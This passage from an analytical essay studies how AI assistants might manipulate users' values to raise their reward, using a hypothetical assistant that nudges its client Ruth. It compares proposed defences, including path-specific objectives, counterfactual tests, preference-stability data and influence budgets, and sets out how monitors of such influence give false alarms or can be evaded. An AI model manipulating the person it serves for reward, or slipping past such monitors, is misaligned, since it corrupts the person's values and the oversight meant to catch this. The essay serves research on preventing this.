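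Case D is an example of causing illegitimate change. The danger of blocking legitimate change is easier to miss. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people adopt an explicit measure of something they care about, they attend to what it captures and stop noticing what it leaves out, so they have fewer occasions to revise the measure. Grades can crowd out curiosity in this way. If Ruth's assistant reports every month whether she has given away a tenth of her income, she may come to think of generosity as that number, and overlook a neighbour who needs a lift to hospital. She then has fewer chances to develop her values, even though the assistant hasn't pushed them in any direction.

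Readers of the essays raised several objections. People take on the values of almost every group they join, often only outwardly at first, and we usually accept this. Antidepressants act directly on the brain and can change what someone cares about, yet few people would call recovery from depression illegitimate. Consent isn't a sufficient test either, because a patient may agree to a drug without knowing that it will make him psychotic. He could also agree to every step of a gradual change that he would have rejected as a whole. In one reader's example, someone is paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more murderous, and therefore more willing to take the next pill.

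Another reader pointed out that some good changes are dangerous to interrupt, like crossing a rope bridge. Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out a good change, but thinks the protection it gives is worth that loss. This seems reasonable for changes an AI system proposes, but the standard is harder to defend as a limit on what Ruth may do to herself.

A program could measure part of Ammann's standard, such as whether Ruth can mute a topic or find out why she received a message. But in case D she could have switched the assistant off at any time and never wanted to.

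### Removing the motive

Designers could avoid deciding which changes are legitimate if the learner had no reason to cause any. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by dividing the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part. Ruth's values are a good example of the delicate part, because it is hard to say what we want for them and deliberate action can easily damage them.

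The learner has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues cut the path. They score each action a as if the delicate part, Z, had developed the way it would have under some default action ā:

score(a) = expected reward of a, with Z as it would have been under ā

In one illustration, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short one. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river and takes the short path. If his position is treated as delicate and the calculation assumes by default that he stays where he is, pushing him earns nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

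In the nudging example, an ordinary assistant scores 5.4 for leaving Ruth alone and 7.4 for nudging her. If her values are labelled delicate and the default is to leave her alone, the chance that Ruth is easily pleased stays at 10 per cent in both calculations. Both options then score 5.4, so the assistant gains nothing by nudging her.

This approach requires the designer to draw the causal diagram, label the delicate parts, choose the default, and estimate how Ruth would have developed under it. The simplest estimate assumes her values stay as they are now. A better one simulates how she would develop under a policy the designer trusts. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot establish the quantities involved without further assumptions.

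Choosing what to label delicate is also a moral decision, as proponents of the method acknowledge. If the designer labels Ruth's beliefs delicate as well as her values, the assistant loses its reason to warn her about a swindler, because a warning helps her only by changing what she believes. If the designer labels only her values, the assistant may still influence her through her beliefs.

### Effects without a motive

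An assistant that has no reason to change Ruth may change her anyway. Suppose short, cheerful messages that mention only her balance save effort worth 0.2 points, but also raise the chance that Ruth becomes easy to please from 10 to 30 per cent. The path-specific score includes the saving but not the change in Ruth, so these messages score 5.6 against 5.4 for fuller ones, and the assistant sends them. For every hundred clients like Ruth, about twenty more become easy to please.

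Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in a simulated recommendation feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences, did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

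The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not meant to influence it seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. They add that stability could fail if the articles that most interest someone happen to be the ones that radicalise him.

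The method also doesn't specify who the principal is. Just as the robot takes the short path once the man is in the river, an assistant with this objective serves whatever Ruth has become. The method makes "obey the present Ruth" a much safer rule, but an assistant following that rule would still obey her after an accidental change.

### Varying the assistant's goals

Armstrong once suggested a way to detect influence without defining it. In an honest process, the values a person ends up with should not depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. A designer could change the assistant's scoring in a way that should not affect Ruth, then check whether she ends up with different values.

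Suppose the designer adds 8 points for serving a Ruth who still wants to give, so that serving her is worth 13 points and serving the easily pleased Ruth is still worth 9. If the assistant cannot affect who she becomes, the bonus does not change its behaviour. If it can, leaving her alone now has an expected score of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.6, and nudging her has an expected score of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.6. The assistant therefore stops nudging, and the chance of an easily pleased Ruth falls from 60 per cent to 10, which shows that the assistant can influence who she becomes.

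The designer cannot run the same Ruth twice, so the test needs either an accurate simulation of her or a large group of similar clients. Armstrong himself also found that the test can fail, because an AI with almost any goal might turn the person into someone who agrees to whatever it suggests. Ruth would then be equally compliant under every scoring scheme, and the test would not detect the change.

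### The paperclip advertisement

To protect their chain of delegates against manipulation, Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing a person with the people she might have become. Suppose a woman watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose because he wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

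Before she watched the advertisement, she would have been just as happy to watch any of a great many others. The AI predicts what she would have concluded after each one. In nearly all of these cases she thinks the paperclip plan is bad, and she thinks otherwise only after watching the advertisement the marketer chose. The AI can therefore discount the view she formed after that advertisement without knowing how it worked, or even that anyone meant to manipulate her.

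The result can depend on how the AI combines the opinions. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible women score the paperclip plan at −10 and the convert scores it at +10,000. The total is +10, so a simple average favours paperclips. Counting how many women approve would avoid this, because the convert's approval would count the same however high her score.

The test requires predicting several years of someone's thinking in many worlds that never happened, including worlds in which the marketer chose differently. Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI could always answer such questions, especially about an opponent smarter than itself. They also assume that successful manipulation is rare. That assumption would fail if every assistant Ruth might have bought earns points from satisfied clients, because most possible Ruths would have been nudged and a Ruth who still gives would be unusual.

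They give their own counterexample, in which people can think clearly only in air very like ours, and most slightly different mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. An AI that considers many mixtures finds that people go mad in nearly all of them. Ordinary air looks like the exception, so an AI applying the test would accept the conclusions people reach when mad.

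Their fix is to presume that the common result is right unless the AI has an argument for favouring another. One such argument is that ordinary air is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They refuse to favour whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include other manipulators. This is a fair criticism of Carroll and colleagues' natural reward evolution, which counts an advertiser's influence on Ruth as part of her natural development.

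Good arguments, like good air, can be rare. If only 3 of 100 reading lists contain the chapter that convinced Ruth in case A, she is an outlier like the woman who loves paperclips. Appealing to the conditions people are used to helps less here, because people have always read, argued and been conned.

### How much people change by themselves

Detecting influence requires knowing how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to influence them. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers to identical pairs of imaginary patients between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. Each session contained 60 pairs, with patients described by eight features such as dependent children and years on the waiting list. The results cover 404 of the 1,410 participants, because the rest missed sessions or failed attention checks.

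Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). A standard preference-learning method made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. Some people came to rely more on the few features they cared about most, which could mean that they were tired or had made up their minds.

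Variation on this scale would trigger many false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 clients and its assistant has altered 20 of them. A monitor asks each client 20 questions to which it knows her usual answer, and raises an alarm if five or more answers differ. If the answers vary independently, the 980 unaltered clients produce roughly these results:

| Chance that an unaltered client departs from her usual answer | False alarms |
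|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 6 |
| 10 per cent | 42 |
| 20 per cent | 363 |

At 10 per cent, the monitor would also catch about 18 of the 20 altered clients if the assistant had reversed five of each client's usual answers. So 42 of its 60 alarms would be for clients nobody had altered. An alarm is a good reason to read the assistant's messages, but not to take away a client's control of her money.

If the variation is random, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce a 10 per cent error to 2.8 per cent and remove nearly all the false alarms. It would do little about gradual change. Repeated questioning may also affect the answers, since people partly form their preferences while being asked about them, according to research collected by Kanwal and Tran. The kidney figures come from hard choices about strangers over at most two weeks, so Ruth's views on her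 own donations may be steadier from day to day but change more over ten years.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think designers should accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences, and should govern how the systems do so. They propose five constraints, which they call meta-preferences, on the whole course of a person's preferences. The last column applies each constraint to case D.

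| Constraint | What it requires | The nudged Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values do not conflict too much | Passes, since she now wants one simple thing |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she does not regret how things went | Passes, since she is delighted |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have left them | Fails, if the limits are tight enough |
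| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors do not grow | Passes, since the assistant told no lies |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | If her wishes are unclear, the system keeps her options open | Probably passes, since she has more money |

Only bounded influence is likely to protect her. At each time t, the designer measures the distance Δ(t) between the preferences expected under the assistant's policy and those expected under the baseline. The distances must not add up to more than a budget B, and none may exceed a limit δ:

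Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose the assistant moves Ruth one point a month on a 100-point scale of generosity. The monthly distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they add up to 55 after ten months, so an assistant with a budget of 60 cannot continue into the eleventh. A wise book recommendation that permanently moves her ten points at once uses up the same budget in six months. A change adds more to the total the longer it lasts, even if it lasts because Ruth thought it through.

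The formula also compares expected preferences, so it can miss some influence. If the baseline Ruth would be at 50, a policy equally likely to send her to 0 or to 100 also has an expected value of 50, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible Ruths would detect this influence.

Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of distance measure, limits and baseline, which they describe as partly moral. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, and accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already on a harmful course, such as an addict. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would justify far more scrutiny of Ruth's assistant than of a weather app.

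### What the history decides for Ruth

In case A, the donations stop. Ruth chose her books, could have put them down, and argued with people who had nothing to gain from her assistant's score. If the assistant recommended the first book, someone should check whether the assistant stood to benefit. The averaging test could wrongly reject her if few other reading lists would have led her to the same view, so it should never be the only test.

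In case B, the methods give different results. Dementia bypassed Ruth's ability to assess her values, which is a reason to continue the payments. Mele's condition does not apply, because nobody manipulated her. The averaging test would probably support stopping the payments, since she develops dementia in nearly every life she might have led. Either result is defensible, but none of these methods depends on whether the payments frighten her now.

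In case C, Ruth agreed to the stimulation, so Mele's condition does not disqualify her wish to spend. The bypassing view might disqualify it, because the current changed her mood without giving her anything to assess. Under Ammann's standard, the answer would depend on two facts that somebody can check: whether Ruth can have the stimulation turned down when she asks, and whether anyone regularly gives her the chance to ask.

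Mele's condition as stated does not protect Ruth in case D, because it requires a sudden reversal and the assistant changed her slowly. A designer would have to extend it to gradual influence. With that extension, the donations continue if an auditor can see from the messages that the assistant pushed her towards the view that suited it. For the assistant not to gain by nudging, the auditor must meet the standard worked out earlier for the independent adviser, accepting fewer than 15 per cent of the nudged Ruths and 90 per cent of those who changed by themselves. Missing logs would make this standard much harder to meet.
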